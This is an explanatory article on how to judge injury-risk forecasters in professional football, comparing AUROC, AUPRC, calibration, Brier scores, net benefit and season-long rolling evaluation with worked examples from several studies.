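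In the ten-player example, the thresholds are at ranks 2 and 9. The false positive rates are 1/8 and 7/8, which average 0.5, so AUROC is 0.5. The alarm rates, which count the injured player at each threshold as flagged, are 2/10 and 9/10. The ratios F/A are 0.625 and 0.972, which average 0.799. Multiplying that average by 0.8 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.361, the average precision found earlier.

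The only difference that depends on the model is the division by A(t). At a high threshold there are few alarms, so A(t) is small and a false alarm gets much more weight than it would at a low threshold, where there are many. AUROC gives false alarms the same weight at every threshold.

Theorem 2 applies this to single corrections. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as an injury case ranked immediately below a non-injury case, and correct it by swapping the two. AUROC rises by the same amount whichever mistake the modeller corrects. AUPRC, according to the theorem, rises more when the mistake is higher in the ranking. In the ten-player example, the modeller could move either injured player up one place:

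| Ranks of the injured players | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 9 (original) | 0.500 | 0.361 |
| 1 and 9 (top mistake corrected) | 0.5625 | 0.611 |
| 2 and 8 (bottom mistake corrected) | 0.5625 | 0.375 |

Each swap puts one more of the 16 pairs in the right order, so AUROC rises by 1/16 both times. Average precision rises 18 times as much from the top swap (0.250) as from the bottom one (0.014).

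Average precision does not always follow the theorem's order. Moving an injury up one place from rank r raises the precision at that injury by j / (r(r − 1)), where j is the number of injuries down to and including it. The gain shrinks quickly with rank but grows with j. If the only two injuries are at ranks 10 and 12, moving the upper one up a place adds 0.0056 to average precision, while moving the lower one up a place adds 0.0076. Such exceptions are small compared with the general pattern. In a full season, moving the first injury from rank 2 to rank 1 adds about 17,000 times as much as moving the thirtieth from rank 1,000 to rank 999.

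AUPRC gives heavy weight to the top of the ranking, which makes it unstable when there are few injuries. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) points out that the precision-recall curve can start anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on prevalence and on how the highest scores are distributed. The Australian club's test season had 13 hamstring injuries. If one of them got the season's highest score by chance, average precision would be at least 1/13 (0.077), about 25 times the prevalence, even if the model was useless for the other 12. AUROC is less sensitive to one lucky case but is still imprecise. With 13 injuries, random scores would produce an AUROC between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of seasons.

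### Which mistakes matter to a club

Whether the top swap deserves more credit depends on what staff do with the ranking. Suppose a physiotherapist can check only the highest-ranked of the ten players. Correcting the top mistake directs the check to a player who would otherwise get hurt, while correcting the bottom one changes nothing. Now suppose prevalence is still 20%, but the check is so quick that staff give it to eight players and skip the two with the lowest scores. Correcting the bottom mistake now brings a player who would get hurt into the checked group, while correcting the top one changes nothing.

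McDermott and colleagues similarly recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how people will use a model, and when missed cases are especially harmful, as in early cancer screening. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than missed cases and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

A club that rests every flagged player is in much the same position as the laboratory, because what harms it is mainly false alarms at the top of the ranking. For such a club, the analysis by McDermott and colleagues supports AUPRC, even though they wrote it to refute the general preference for AUPRC. This support depends on the harm from false alarms, so it would still apply if injuries were common.

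Clubs that respond to an alarm with a short conversation have less reason to choose AUPRC. AUROC does not fit their needs exactly either, because it gives equal credit for corrections anywhere in the ranking. If missed injuries matter most, a score should give extra credit for corrections near the bottom. Neither AUPRC nor AUROC sets its weights by how much a false alarm or a missed injury actually matters to the club.

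### Injury-prone groups of players

Theorem 3 concerns squads containing groups with different injury rates. McDermott and colleagues assume that the model's probabilities are accurate for the lower-rate group. As that group's injury rate approaches zero, the correction that would raise AUPRC most almost certainly involves two cases from the higher-rate group. Players in the lower-rate group seldom get high scores, so few of the model's mistakes about them are near the top of the ranking, where corrections raise AUPRC most.

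Another simulation used two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. Choosing corrections by AUPRC mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group, while choosing them by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups about equally. In a more realistic version, where each step could make some rankings worse, choosing by AUPRC reduced the AUROC of the 1% group. Tests on four real datasets, covering income, reoffending, law exams and hospital deaths, gave mixed results where the groups had similar rates, but the bias towards the higher-rate group grew as the rates moved further apart.

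None of these experiments tested this in athletes, but similar conditions occur in sport. In the Icelandic study that Bahr describes, a previous hamstring strain was a strong risk factor, yet nine of the 19 new strains happened to players without one. A modeller who chose between models by AUPRC could pick one that ranks the previously injured players well but barely distinguishes among the rest. A club might accept this if it only has time to protect the players at highest risk. It should at least calculate AUROC separately for players with and without a previous injury, to see whether the model ranks either group poorly.

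### The defence of AUROC and its limits

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" when events are rare. They argue that AUROC measures how well a model separates people with and without the event, and that critics fault it for omitting costs it was never meant to include. They object that AUPRC mixes this separation with prevalence, leaves out correct non-alarms and has no clear interpretation. The last objection is a little harsh because, by Theorem 1, AUPRC is the average precision a club would get if it set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen injury.

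AUROC also has a weakness, in that it can rise when the data contain many easy cases. Richardson and colleagues added large numbers of very low-scoring negatives to a real dataset on antibodies, which raised AUROC but did not change AUPRC. They attribute the rise to the task becoming easier, because AUROC did not rise when they added negatives at random.

Rest days, which make up about 62% of the player-days in the Irish rugby records, could do the same in injury data. A forecaster that ranks every rest day lowest and the other days at random would have an AUROC of 0.5 on training and match days alone, but about 0.81 with rest days included. Its AUPRC would be about 0.005 in both cases. AUROC is therefore comparable between squads only if researchers use the same rules for which player-sessions to include. Easy recovery sessions could cause a milder version of the problem.

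As a compromise, Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC, which uses only the part of the curve below a chosen false positive rate. This focuses the measure on high scores without making it depend on prevalence. In their antibody data, an advanced model beat a simple one by 0.02 on full AUROC and by 0.07 on partial AUROC with the false positive rate limited to 10%. For the invented squad, a 10% limit would allow 396 false alarms a season, or about ten a week, so a club would probably want a much lower one. Van Calster and colleagues reject the method because the acceptable false positive rate depends on prevalence and recall, so a fixed limit is not based on the consequences of the decision.

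Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) argues that AUROC favours neither class but does not reflect the number of errors. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both area-under-the-curve scores for users who must limit the share of alarms that are false, and proposes a score based on the highest recall a model can reach within that limit. This is close to what a coach would ask for, such as catching as many injuries as possible while no more than four in five alarms are false.

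Even defenders of AUROC accept that it cannot show whether a model is worth using. Van Calster and colleagues state that no AUROC value is high enough to make a model "useful", whether the event is rare or common. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violence, estimates that a tool with an AUROC of 0.70 has a precision of about 70% when prevalence is 50%, but only about 10% when it is 3%.

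Forecasters with similar AUROCs can raise very different numbers of false alarms. For a rule with a single threshold, AUROC is (1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2, which is 0.67 for Rossi and colleagues' explosive-distance rule and 0.725 for the invented squad's forecaster. Over the squad's season, the explosive-distance rule would raise about 2,260 false alarms and the forecaster 198.

Both areas also leave out the size of the forecast probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave AUROC and AUPRC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. A player with a 10% chance of injury would then get a forecast of 0.1%, and a coach who relied on that number would let the player train.

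## The case for judging a forecaster by its probabilities and the cost of errors

A third group of researchers thinks the forecaster should supply a trustworthy probability and staff should decide what to do with it. The model might estimate that a player has a 4% chance of injury in tomorrow's session. Whether that is high enough to change the player's training depends on how much worse an injury is than an unnecessary change, and the model can't learn this from its data. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends training on the data as they are, then working out the best decision from the model's probabilities and the stated costs, whenever the two kinds of error differ in cost.

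Evaluators then have to check whether the probabilities are right, and whether decisions based on them do more good than harm.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often injuries occur. For example, about 4% of player-sessions with a 4% forecast should be followed by an injury. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

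- **Mean calibration** compares the average forecast with the observed injury rate. Suppose the invented squad's probabilities add up to 80 over the season. The model then expects 80 injuries, but only 40 occur, so the ratio of observed to expected injuries is 0.5. The calibration intercept measures the same error in log odds. It is the amount to add to the log odds of every forecast to make the average correct, and a negative value means the forecasts are too high.
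- **Weak calibration** also requires the right spread. The calibration slope is 1 when the spread is right. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated, which is often a sign of overfitting.
- **Moderate calibration** requires the forecasts to be right at every level of risk. To check this, evaluators draw a calibration plot of observed injury rates against forecast probabilities. They can sort the player-sessions into ten equal groups by forecast, or fit a smooth curve.
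- **Strong calibration** requires the forecasts to be right for every combination of inputs, which is practically unachievable.

Van Calster and colleagues prefer the smoothed plot to any single number, because one model can overestimate some risks and underestimate others.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. A forecast of 1% for every player-session would match the invented squad's injury rate exactly but would not help the coach choose whom to protect. The forecaster must also separate risky sessions from safe ones, and AUROC measures how well it does this.

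A change in the injury rate can also ruin calibration. If a model had learned the Australian club's non-contact injury rate of 3.5% and kept forecasting that average in the third season, when the rate was 1.4%, it would have expected 2.5 times too many injuries. Elkan derives a correction, which is simplest in odds. For an old base rate b and a new one b′:

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

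A forecast of 10% at the old rate becomes about 4.2% at the new one. The correction assumes that the base rate has changed but that injury and non-injury cases each look the same as before. It also requires the new rate, which staff won't know until well into the season. Resampling the training data distorts probabilities in a similar way.

### The Brier score and proper measures

The Brier score combines calibration and separation in one number. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an injury and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

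When injuries are rare, even a forecast that gives everyone the same probability can get a low Brier score. Forecasting the base rate p for everyone scores p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the cases are positive but only 0.0099 when 1% are, as in the invented squad. (The preprint by Van Calster and colleagues gives 0.09 for a 1% prevalence, which is a slip.) The scaled Brier score corrects for this by dividing the forecaster's score by the base-rate forecast's score and subtracting the result from 1. A perfect forecaster then scores 1 and the base-rate forecast scores 0.

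| Forecasts for the invented squad | Brier score | Scaled Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for everyone | 0.0100 | −0.01 |
| 1% for everyone | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 9.2% after an alarm, 0.5% otherwise | 0.0095 | 0.04 |
| 50% after an alarm, 0.5% otherwise | 0.0186 | −0.88 |

The forecasts in the last two rows rank the player-sessions identically, so they have the same AUROC. Their Brier scores differ because a 50% forecast greatly exaggerates the risk after an alarm. But even the well-calibrated version improves on the base-rate forecast by only 4%, and scores of 0.0095 and 0.0099 would look the same to most readers.

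The Brier score is a proper measure, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster gives the correct probabilities. For a player whose true risk is 10%, the expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.09 for a forecast of 10%, 0.10 for a forecast of 0%, and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The average absolute difference between forecast and outcome is improper. For the same player, it is expected to be 0.18 for the correct forecast and 0.10 for a forecast of 0%, so a forecaster would score better by reporting no risk.

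The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected score. AUROC is semi-proper, because wrong probabilities score just as well if they rank cases in the same order as the correct ones.

Accuracy, F1 and other scores based on alarms are improper at most thresholds that matter in practice. Van Calster and colleagues demonstrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a group of 894 women, there were 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted. Recalibrating the model improved its Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118. But at a 10% threshold, often recommended for advanced surgery, recalibration lowered its accuracy from 0.79 to 0.69 and its F1 from 0.82 to 0.76.

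The scores fell because the corrected probabilities put more women over the threshold, many of whom had benign tumours. Using a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, while accuracy and F1 give an unnecessary operation the same weight as a missed cancer. A researcher who used F1 to choose between the two versions would have picked the one with the worse probabilities.

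### What Van Calster and colleagues recommend

The review by Van Calster and colleagues assesses 32 measures on two criteria. A measure should be proper, and it should either describe only statistical performance or correctly account for the costs of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and only F1 meets neither. F1 fails the second criterion because it ignores correct non-alarms, and so mixes statistical performance with a judgement about usefulness without stating the costs of errors. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), has the same counts.

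For every study, both versions recommend AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of practical value such as net benefit, and a plot of the forecast probabilities for cases with and without the event.

Precision and recall are not on the list, but Van Calster and colleagues allow them as extra description. They would report precision together with the share of non-alarms that are correct, and recall together with specificity. They consider precision more practical than recall, since a doctor knows whether there was an alarm but not yet what will happen to the patient. Under their recommendations, an analyst can still tell a coach how many alarms to expect and how many will be right, but cannot choose a model on those figures alone.

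### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a needlessly modified session costs 1 unit and a missed injury costs C units. A player has a probability q of injury. If the coach modifies the session, it is needless with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is 1 − q. If the coach leaves the session alone, the expected cost is qC. Modifying is better when

qC > 1 − q, or q > 1 / (1 + C)

If a missed injury is as bad as 9 needless changes, the coach should act when the forecast probability of injury is above 10%, or above 1% if it is as bad as 99. The threshold depends only on how bad the two errors are relative to each other, so it stays the same however rare injuries are.

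The costs are easy to count inconsistently. The derivation above assigns no cost to modifying a session when an injury would have followed, but the player loses the session whether or not one would have. If a modified session always costs 1 and the injury itself costs K, the rule becomes q > 1/K. The two rules agree because C = K − 1, which is the cost of the injury minus the cost of the session the club would have given up to prevent it.

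Elkan warns against mixing the two baselines and finds this mistake in a published dataset on bank loans. The dataset's cost table treats refusing a bad customer as free and refusing a good one as a loss, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. In sport, this mistake matters most for short injuries. If an injury leads to three missed sessions in total, the correct threshold is 33%, but a coach who wrongly set C to 3 would get 25%.

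The formula also needs well-calibrated probabilities. When a model ranks cases well but its probabilities are too extreme, Elkan suggests testing different thresholds on data to find the best one instead. This is less reliable for a club with a few dozen injuries, because one or two injuries can move the best threshold a long way.

### Net benefit and the decision curve

Net benefit adds up the value of a forecaster's alarms at a given cost ratio:

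net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms / C) / player-sessions

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. The importer must convert the expenses to dollars before subtracting them from the income. True alarms are the income, false alarms are the expenses, and 1/C is the exchange rate.

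At a cost ratio of 100, the invented squad's 20 true alarms and 198 false ones give 20 − 1.98, or about 18. The season's alarms are therefore worth as much as 18 true alarms with no false ones. Dividing by 4,000 player-sessions gives a net benefit of 0.0045. The highest possible value is the prevalence, here 0.01, so some researchers divide net benefit by prevalence, which gives 0.45.

A forecaster is worth using only if it leads to better decisions than a club could make without one. The standard comparisons are modifying every session and modifying none. The table shows results for the forecaster and both comparisons in the invented squad, multiplied by 4,000 to give injuries per season.

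| Cost of a missed injury (C) | Follow the alarms | Modify every session | Modify none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −19.6 | −752 | 0 |
| 20 | 10.1 | −158 | 0 |
| 100 | 18.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 500 | 19.6 | 32.1 | 0 |

With these fixed alarms, the forecaster is the best option when C is between about 10 and 188. Below 10, the false alarms do more harm than the true ones prevent. Above 188, missed injuries are so harmful that the club should modify every session. The corresponding thresholds run from 0.53%, the injury rate without an alarm, to 9.2%, the rate with one. An alarm is useful only if it moves a player's estimated risk across the coach's threshold.

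A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds. A forecaster that supplies probabilities can raise different alarms at each threshold, so if its probabilities are well calibrated, its curve shows the best use of its forecasts at each cost ratio. The graph includes a line for modifying every session and another, at zero, for modifying none. Vickers and colleagues recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit at every threshold that reasonable people might choose.

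Poor calibration can push the curve below zero even when AUROC is good. If a model overestimates every risk tenfold, a coach with a 5% threshold would modify sessions for players whose real risk is 0.5%.

### Hamstring injuries at three cost ratios

Carey and colleagues did not calculate net benefit, but their hamstring results at cost ratios of 50, 100 and 1,000, which they call arbitrary, are enough to do so. At a ratio of 100, the 510 false alarms count as much as 5.1 missed injuries. Subtracting 5.1 from the 7 injuries caught leaves a gain of 1.9.

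| Cost of a missed injury (C) | Threshold, 1 / (1 + C) | Follow the alarms | Modify every session | Modify none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.96% | 0.6 | −80 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 1.9 | −34 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 9.5 | 8.3 | 0 |

The last three columns are again in injuries per season. Divided by the season's 4,664 player-sessions, the model's net benefit is about 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.0020.

The model beats both alternatives at all three ratios, but only slightly. At a ratio of 1,000, a club with no model could get 8.3 of the 9.5 by modifying every session, so the model's own contribution is about 1.1 injuries. It misses one injury that modifying every session would have prevented, but avoids about 2,200 needless changes.

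These gains also depend on a few injuries. At a ratio of 100, the model's net benefit would have been slightly negative if it had caught five injuries instead of seven with the same number of false alarms.

Carey and colleagues probably chose the thresholds in hindsight. They describe the figures as "estimated optimal performance" and give no rule for setting a threshold from the two training seasons. If they picked the thresholds that worked best in the test season, a club using the model in real time would have done worse. For a fair test, they would need to fix each threshold beforehand, either at 1 / (1 + C) or at the best value in the training data. Their figures are also medians of 50 runs, so the recall and false positive rate at a given cost ratio may not come from the same run.

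The calculation also assumes that a modified session always prevents the injury. At a ratio of 100, the false alarms are equivalent to 5.1 injuries, so the gain disappears if modified sessions prevent fewer than about three in four of the seven correctly predicted injuries.

A club that doubts that its preventive measures work should use a higher threshold. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks that causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, only patients with a risk above 10% should take it. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. Carey and colleagues' data provide no such figure for easing a footballer's training.

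Good probabilities can still lead to harmful decisions. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a medical model can have good discrimination or calibration after doctors start using it and still make patients worse off, because its forecasts can become self-fulfilling. They argue that evaluators should study a model's effect on decisions and outcomes as well as its predictive performance. In a club, a high-risk forecast might lead to repeated rest that leaves a player less fit and therefore more likely to get injured, which would make the forecast look correct.

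### Weighting injuries by their length

With a single value of C, a three-day strain counts as much as a torn knee ligament. *Informed Injury Prediction in Elite Football*, an April 2025 preprint by Huth, Canal-Simón and colleagues, uses the length of injuries to set the threshold. Its data cover four seasons of Barcelona's first women's team, with 34 players and 83 non-contact injuries. An injury followed 0.62% of records. A few very long injuries raised the average absence to 37.8 days, while the median was 23.

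Their method has three steps:

1. A survival model estimates how a player's risk builds up with each minute of activity. Ninety minutes therefore always carries a higher risk than 70, which an ordinary classifier doesn't guarantee.
2. A calibration step adjusts the probabilities to match the injury rates in a separate part of the data. Before this step, the model's forecasts were too low.
3. A decision rule compares the cost of resting the player with the expected cost of letting her play. The club states how many training sessions one match is worth.

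Huth and colleagues consider a player with a 5% injury risk before a training session. There is one match a week, and each match counts as much as five training sessions. If she rests, she misses one session, equivalent to 0.2 matches. If she has a seven-day injury, she misses one match and six sessions, equivalent to 2.2 matches, so the expected loss is 5% of that, or 0.11 matches. For injuries of 14 and 21 days, the expected losses are 0.22 and 0.33 matches. Resting is therefore worthwhile if the injury would last two or three weeks, but not if it would last one.

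The club must then decide how certain it wants to be before it rests the player. If the three lengths are equally likely, resting is the better choice in 67% of cases. A club that requires 50% certainty would rest the player, and one that requires 70% would let her play.

This last step departs from the usual theory, which compares average costs. With a 50% requirement, the rule in effect uses the median injury length. The average is much higher in these data, so minimising expected cost would mean resting players more often. Stricter requirements widen the gap and performed badly in the test.

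Huth and colleagues measure success by "availability gain", the playing time saved by catching injuries minus the time lost to all the rests. In one of their examples, a model catches one injury and raises 50 false alarms, and a match counts as ten training sessions. The club loses the equivalent of 4.9 matches if the injured player would have missed two training sessions, but gains 0.6 if the player would have missed three matches and 27 sessions. Precision, recall and F1 are the same in both cases.

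They then replayed the 2022/23 season week by week. With the 50% requirement, the model caught 5 of 22 injuries and raised about 92 alarms, of which about one in 18 was correct, giving an F1 of only 0.09. The squad still gained 20.1 matches' worth of availability. The model never recommended resting a player for a match, so the 92 rests took away only training time, equivalent to about 18 matches, while the five injuries would have taken away about 38. Requiring 80% or 90% certainty made the gain slightly negative.

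The result shows how a forecaster with a poor F1 could still help a club, but it isn't reliable evidence that this one would. About half the saving would have to be real to cover the cost of the rests. Huth and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is not a causal effect, since a rested player may get injured later anyway. On the other hand, the measure doesn't count any benefit from a rest two days before an injury, even if the rest might have prevented it. The model's most influential inputs also included running intensity and accelerations from the day of the session, which a coach deciding beforehand whether to rest a player would not have.

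The same arithmetic helps to judge the cost ratios that Carey and colleagues used. On the example's schedule, an average Barcelona absence of 37.8 days equals about 59 training sessions in lost time. Lost time alone therefore gives a ratio close to 50, and at that ratio the Australian model caught one hamstring injury in 13. To justify a ratio of 100 or 1,000, a club would have to include other harms, such as pain, the risk of another injury, and damage to the player's career.

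### Who decides the costs

People within a club will disagree about those harms. A coach before a cup final might think that an injury is only five times as bad as leaving out a fit player, while the team doctor might say 50 times. A player whose contract is about to expire could have more to lose from an injury than the club, or could want to play whatever the risk. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio of harms as typically subjective and different for each doctor and patient.

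Medicine has the same problem. Van Calster and colleagues' ovarian cancer group asked clinicians from several countries how high the probability of cancer should be before advanced surgery, and the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A clinician with a 5% threshold would accept 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, while one with a 40% threshold would accept only 1.5.

Vickers and colleagues answer that nobody can use a forecast without some threshold, so refusing to state the costs of errors only hides them. A decision curve also lets staff use a forecast without fully agreeing on those costs. The invented squad's doctor, at 50, and a colleague who prefers 150 would both benefit from following the forecaster's alarms, while the coach, at 5, would do better to ignore them. The curve can't settle their disagreement with the coach, but it shows the staff that they disagree about costs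 and that a better AUROC might not resolve this.

Net benefit also counts each error separately, though resting two central defenders for the same match could hurt the team more than twice as much as resting one. A club can set a higher cost for important matches, as Huth and colleagues do, but the cost of resting one player may still depend on who else is missing.

### Too few injuries to check the probabilities

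The harder practical problem is that clubs have too few injuries to check calibration. Van Calster and colleagues cite early guidance to use at least 100 to 200 events, and say that comparing the calibration of several models often takes more. The invented squad would need two and a half to five seasons to record 100 to 200 injuries. Carey and colleagues had 67 non-contact injuries in their test season, including those that caused no absence. Leckey and colleagues had 54, and Huth and colleagues had 22.

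With so few injuries, even a large error in the forecast probabilities can go unnoticed. The invented squad had 20 injuries after 218 alarms, a rate of 9.2%, but the true risk after an alarm could plausibly be from about 6% to 14%. A coach who acts only when the risk is at least 10% would not know whether to act on the alarms. The rest of a calibration plot would be no clearer, because ten equal groups would average only four injuries each.

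In *Hamstring Strain Injury Risk in Soccer*, Kekelekis, Musa and colleagues (2025) tested a model on 37 amateur players, five of whom were injured during the season. They report a calibration slope of 0.85 and an intercept of −0.12, which they interpret as mild overfitting with slightly overestimated risks. Five injuries are too few to support such a precise interpretation. Even if the model's predicted risks had added up to two injuries, or to eleven, the difference from the five observed could be due to chance. Kekelekis and colleagues do describe their model as exploratory.

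Huth and colleagues had more data, but their checks are also limited. Their calibration curve averages over 400 random divisions of the same three seasons, so opposite errors can cancel out. For the replayed season, they compare the expected and observed running totals of injuries. A close match supports mean calibration, but the total could be right even if the forecasts were too high for some players and too low for others.

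Net benefit has the same uncertainty. Contrary to common practice, Vickers and colleagues, who support the measure, argue that confidence intervals are usually unnecessary because a decision-maker should pick the option with the highest expected value. They compare this to choosing between two bus routes that average 30 and 35 minutes. A person in a hurry should take the faster one even if the difference isn't statistically significant.

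The comparison suits a club that must choose between two forecasters it already has. It is less helpful to a club deciding whether to introduce one, because a new forecaster takes money and staff time, and the club can wait for another season of data. Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals can help show whether more research is needed. More is clearly needed here, because there were 13 injuries and the gain would disappear if the model had caught two fewer.

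## The case for simulating a season week by week

How a researcher produces the forecasts affects every score discussed so far. On a Sunday evening in November, a club's staff have data only up to that day and must make decisions about the week ahead. A season simulation puts the model in the same position by giving it only the information the club would have had at each point in a past season.

In their 2021 review, Rossi and colleagues call this kind of test mandatory for finding out how a model would perform in a club that collects new data every day. Besides their own weekly replay, they knew of only one injury study that had tested a finished model on later data, by Carey and colleagues, who used a single test season.

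### The procedure

1. Sort the player-sessions by date.
2. Wait for a first block of data, for example six weeks, with enough injuries to train a model.
3. At the end of the week, take only the player-sessions whose outcomes are already known. Use them to fill in missing values, scale the inputs, select features, resample, tune the model's settings, train it and set the alarm threshold.
4. Forecast every player-session of the following week with that model, using each player's data up to the moment of the forecast.
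5. Record the scores and alarms.
6. When the week is over, add its player-sessions and their outcomes to the training data.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the season ends.
8. Pool all the recorded forecasts and count the true alarms, false alarms, missed injuries and correct non-alarms.

Each week, the invented squad has 100 player-sessions and about one injury. The first model would be trained on 600 player-sessions with about six injuries, and the last on 3,900 player-sessions with about 39 injuries. The pooled score would cover 34 weeks, with 3,400 forecasts and about 34 injuries.

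Leakage happens most easily at step 3. Suppose a GPS unit fails in October and the researcher fills the gap with the player's average for the season. That average includes data from the following March, which did not exist in October. Scaling the inputs by the season's highest value causes the same problem, as does choosing the threshold after looking at the whole season's results. Resampling also has to use only past data, because synthetic injury cases closely resemble the real ones they come from.

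A model's inputs can change more often than the model itself. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) distinguishes updating, in which a trained model receives new data, from recalibrating, in which the modeller retrains it. In a weekly replay, a player's recent load changes after every session, but the model that turns it into a score stays fixed until the end of the week.

### Origins in other kinds of forecasting

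Business forecasters have tested models this way for decades. They call it rolling-origin evaluation, where the origin is the date when the known data end. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* credits Armstrong and Grohman with one of the first descriptions, in 1972. Researchers who work with continuous streams of data, such as sensor readings, call it "prequential" or "test-then-train" evaluation, because they test the model on each new observation before training it on that observation. *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) traces that idea to a 1984 paper by Dawid.

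The main reason to simulate a whole season is that it tests a forecaster under many different conditions. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) uses test windows of 364 steps for daily sales and 52 for weekly sales, so each test covers a whole year. A football club would similarly want to see how well a forecaster performs during pre-season training, crowded winter weeks and the last matches of the season.

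### Choices that change the result

The researcher has to decide how much past data to train the model on. A growing window keeps everything, while a sliding window drops the oldest data as new data arrive. Most forecasters prefer a growing window, especially for short series, according to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), another retail study. Injury data are like a short series because they contain so few injuries. A ten-week sliding window would leave the invented squad's model with about ten injuries to learn from, however long the season had lasted.

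A sliding window makes more sense once a club has several seasons of data and the oldest have become misleading. The Australian club, where the injury rate more than halved, might have done better to drop its first season from the training data. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* also describes a compromise for short series, starting with a growing window and switching to a sliding one later.

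The retraining interval should match what the club would do in practice. For the invented squad, each weekly retraining adds about one injury to the data. Daily retraining would rarely change the model, while monthly retraining would keep the first model, built on six injuries, in use for four weeks.

Labels that look several days ahead need a gap between the training data and the forecasts. If the label covers the five days after a session and the researcher retrains the model on Sunday night, only sessions up to Tuesday have complete labels. The researcher must leave out the later sessions until the following week. Including only those of them that have already led to an injury would make injuries look too common in the latest data. Even a next-session label needs a small gap, since the outcome of a player's last session of the week is unknown until the player trains or plays again.

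Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, tested a longer gap, leaving out a whole block of data to make the training and test sets more independent. A club has less reason to do this. Monday's workload averages overlap heavily with Sunday's, but the club would have Sunday's data when it made Monday's forecast, so the overlap is a legitimate advantage.

Retail studies average the error over all the steps, but averaging weekly precision would be misleading. If one week has one alarm, which is true, and the next has nine, of which one is true, the average precision is 56%. Pooling the alarms gives 20%, because only two of the ten were true. Precision is also undefined for a week with no alarms. Pooling works less well for AUROC, because a score of 0.6 from October's model may not mean the same as 0.6 from April's. The evaluator can avoid this problem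 by comparing injury and non-injury cases only within the same week.

A cumulative score counts every forecast since the replay began, including the poor early ones. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) gives this as one reason test-then-train results look more pessimistic than results from a separate test set. A club can instead score only a recent window of forecasts. The cumulative score is more useful to a club about to start collecting data, while a club that already has a season of data would learn more from the recent score. But with one injury a week, an eight-week window contains only about eight injuries, so its score would change sharply from week to week.

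### Five months at an Italian club

The replay by Rossi and colleagues covers 23 weeks at one Italian professional club, from January to the end of May 2014. The 26 players wore GPS units in training, and medical staff recorded 23 non-contact injuries. Half the players had none. (The paper's counts of injuries per player add up to only 21, as do its counts by length of absence, so two injuries may not have entered the analysis.)

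Rossi and colleagues imagined a club that starts collecting data at the first training session of the season. At the end of each week, they resampled the data to add synthetic injury cases, selected features and trained a decision tree, which classifies player-sessions through a series of yes-or-no questions. They used the tree to forecast the following week's injuries and scored the forecasts cumulatively. They started forecasting in week 6 because the first weeks had so little data.

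From then until the end of the season, the tree caught 9 of 14 injuries, with a precision of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.60. These figures imply 16 alarms, of which seven were false:

precision = 9 / 16 = 0.56

F1 = (2 × 9) / (2 × 9 + 7 + 5) = 0.60

This result looks impressive. The whole squad would have had about one alarm a week, and more than half would have been correct. At a prevalence of just over 2%, 16 random alarms would catch fewer than one injury on average. Recall was 64%, lower than the 80% in random cross-validation, but precision was slightly higher.

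The decision tree missed many of the injuries in the early weeks and caught most of those in the second half of the period. It outperformed all the other models only from week 14, so a club in week 6 could not have known to trust it.

The selected inputs were also unstable. One measure, based on the number of a player's previous injuries and how recently the player had returned from one, was in every weekly model. The other inputs kept changing, as the supplementary tables of Rossi and colleagues show:

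| Weeks of training data | Inputs selected besides previous injury |
|---|---|
| 6 | Metabolic distance (average), hard decelerations (workload ratio) |
| 7 and 8 | High-speed distance (average), total distance (monotony) |
| 9 | High-speed distance (average), accelerations (average), high-intensity distance per minute (workload ratio), explosive distance (monotony) |
| 10 | High-speed distance (average) |
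| 11 | High-speed distance (average), decelerations (latest session), high-intensity distance per minute (average), explosive distance (monotony) |
| 12 | High-speed distance (average), accelerations (latest session), hard decelerations (workload ratio) |
| 13 | High-speed distance (average and workload ratio), fatigue index (monotony) |
| 14 | High-speed distance (average), total distance (monotony) |
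| 15 | Accelerations (average) |
| 16 to 21 | High-speed distance (average), total distance (monotony) |

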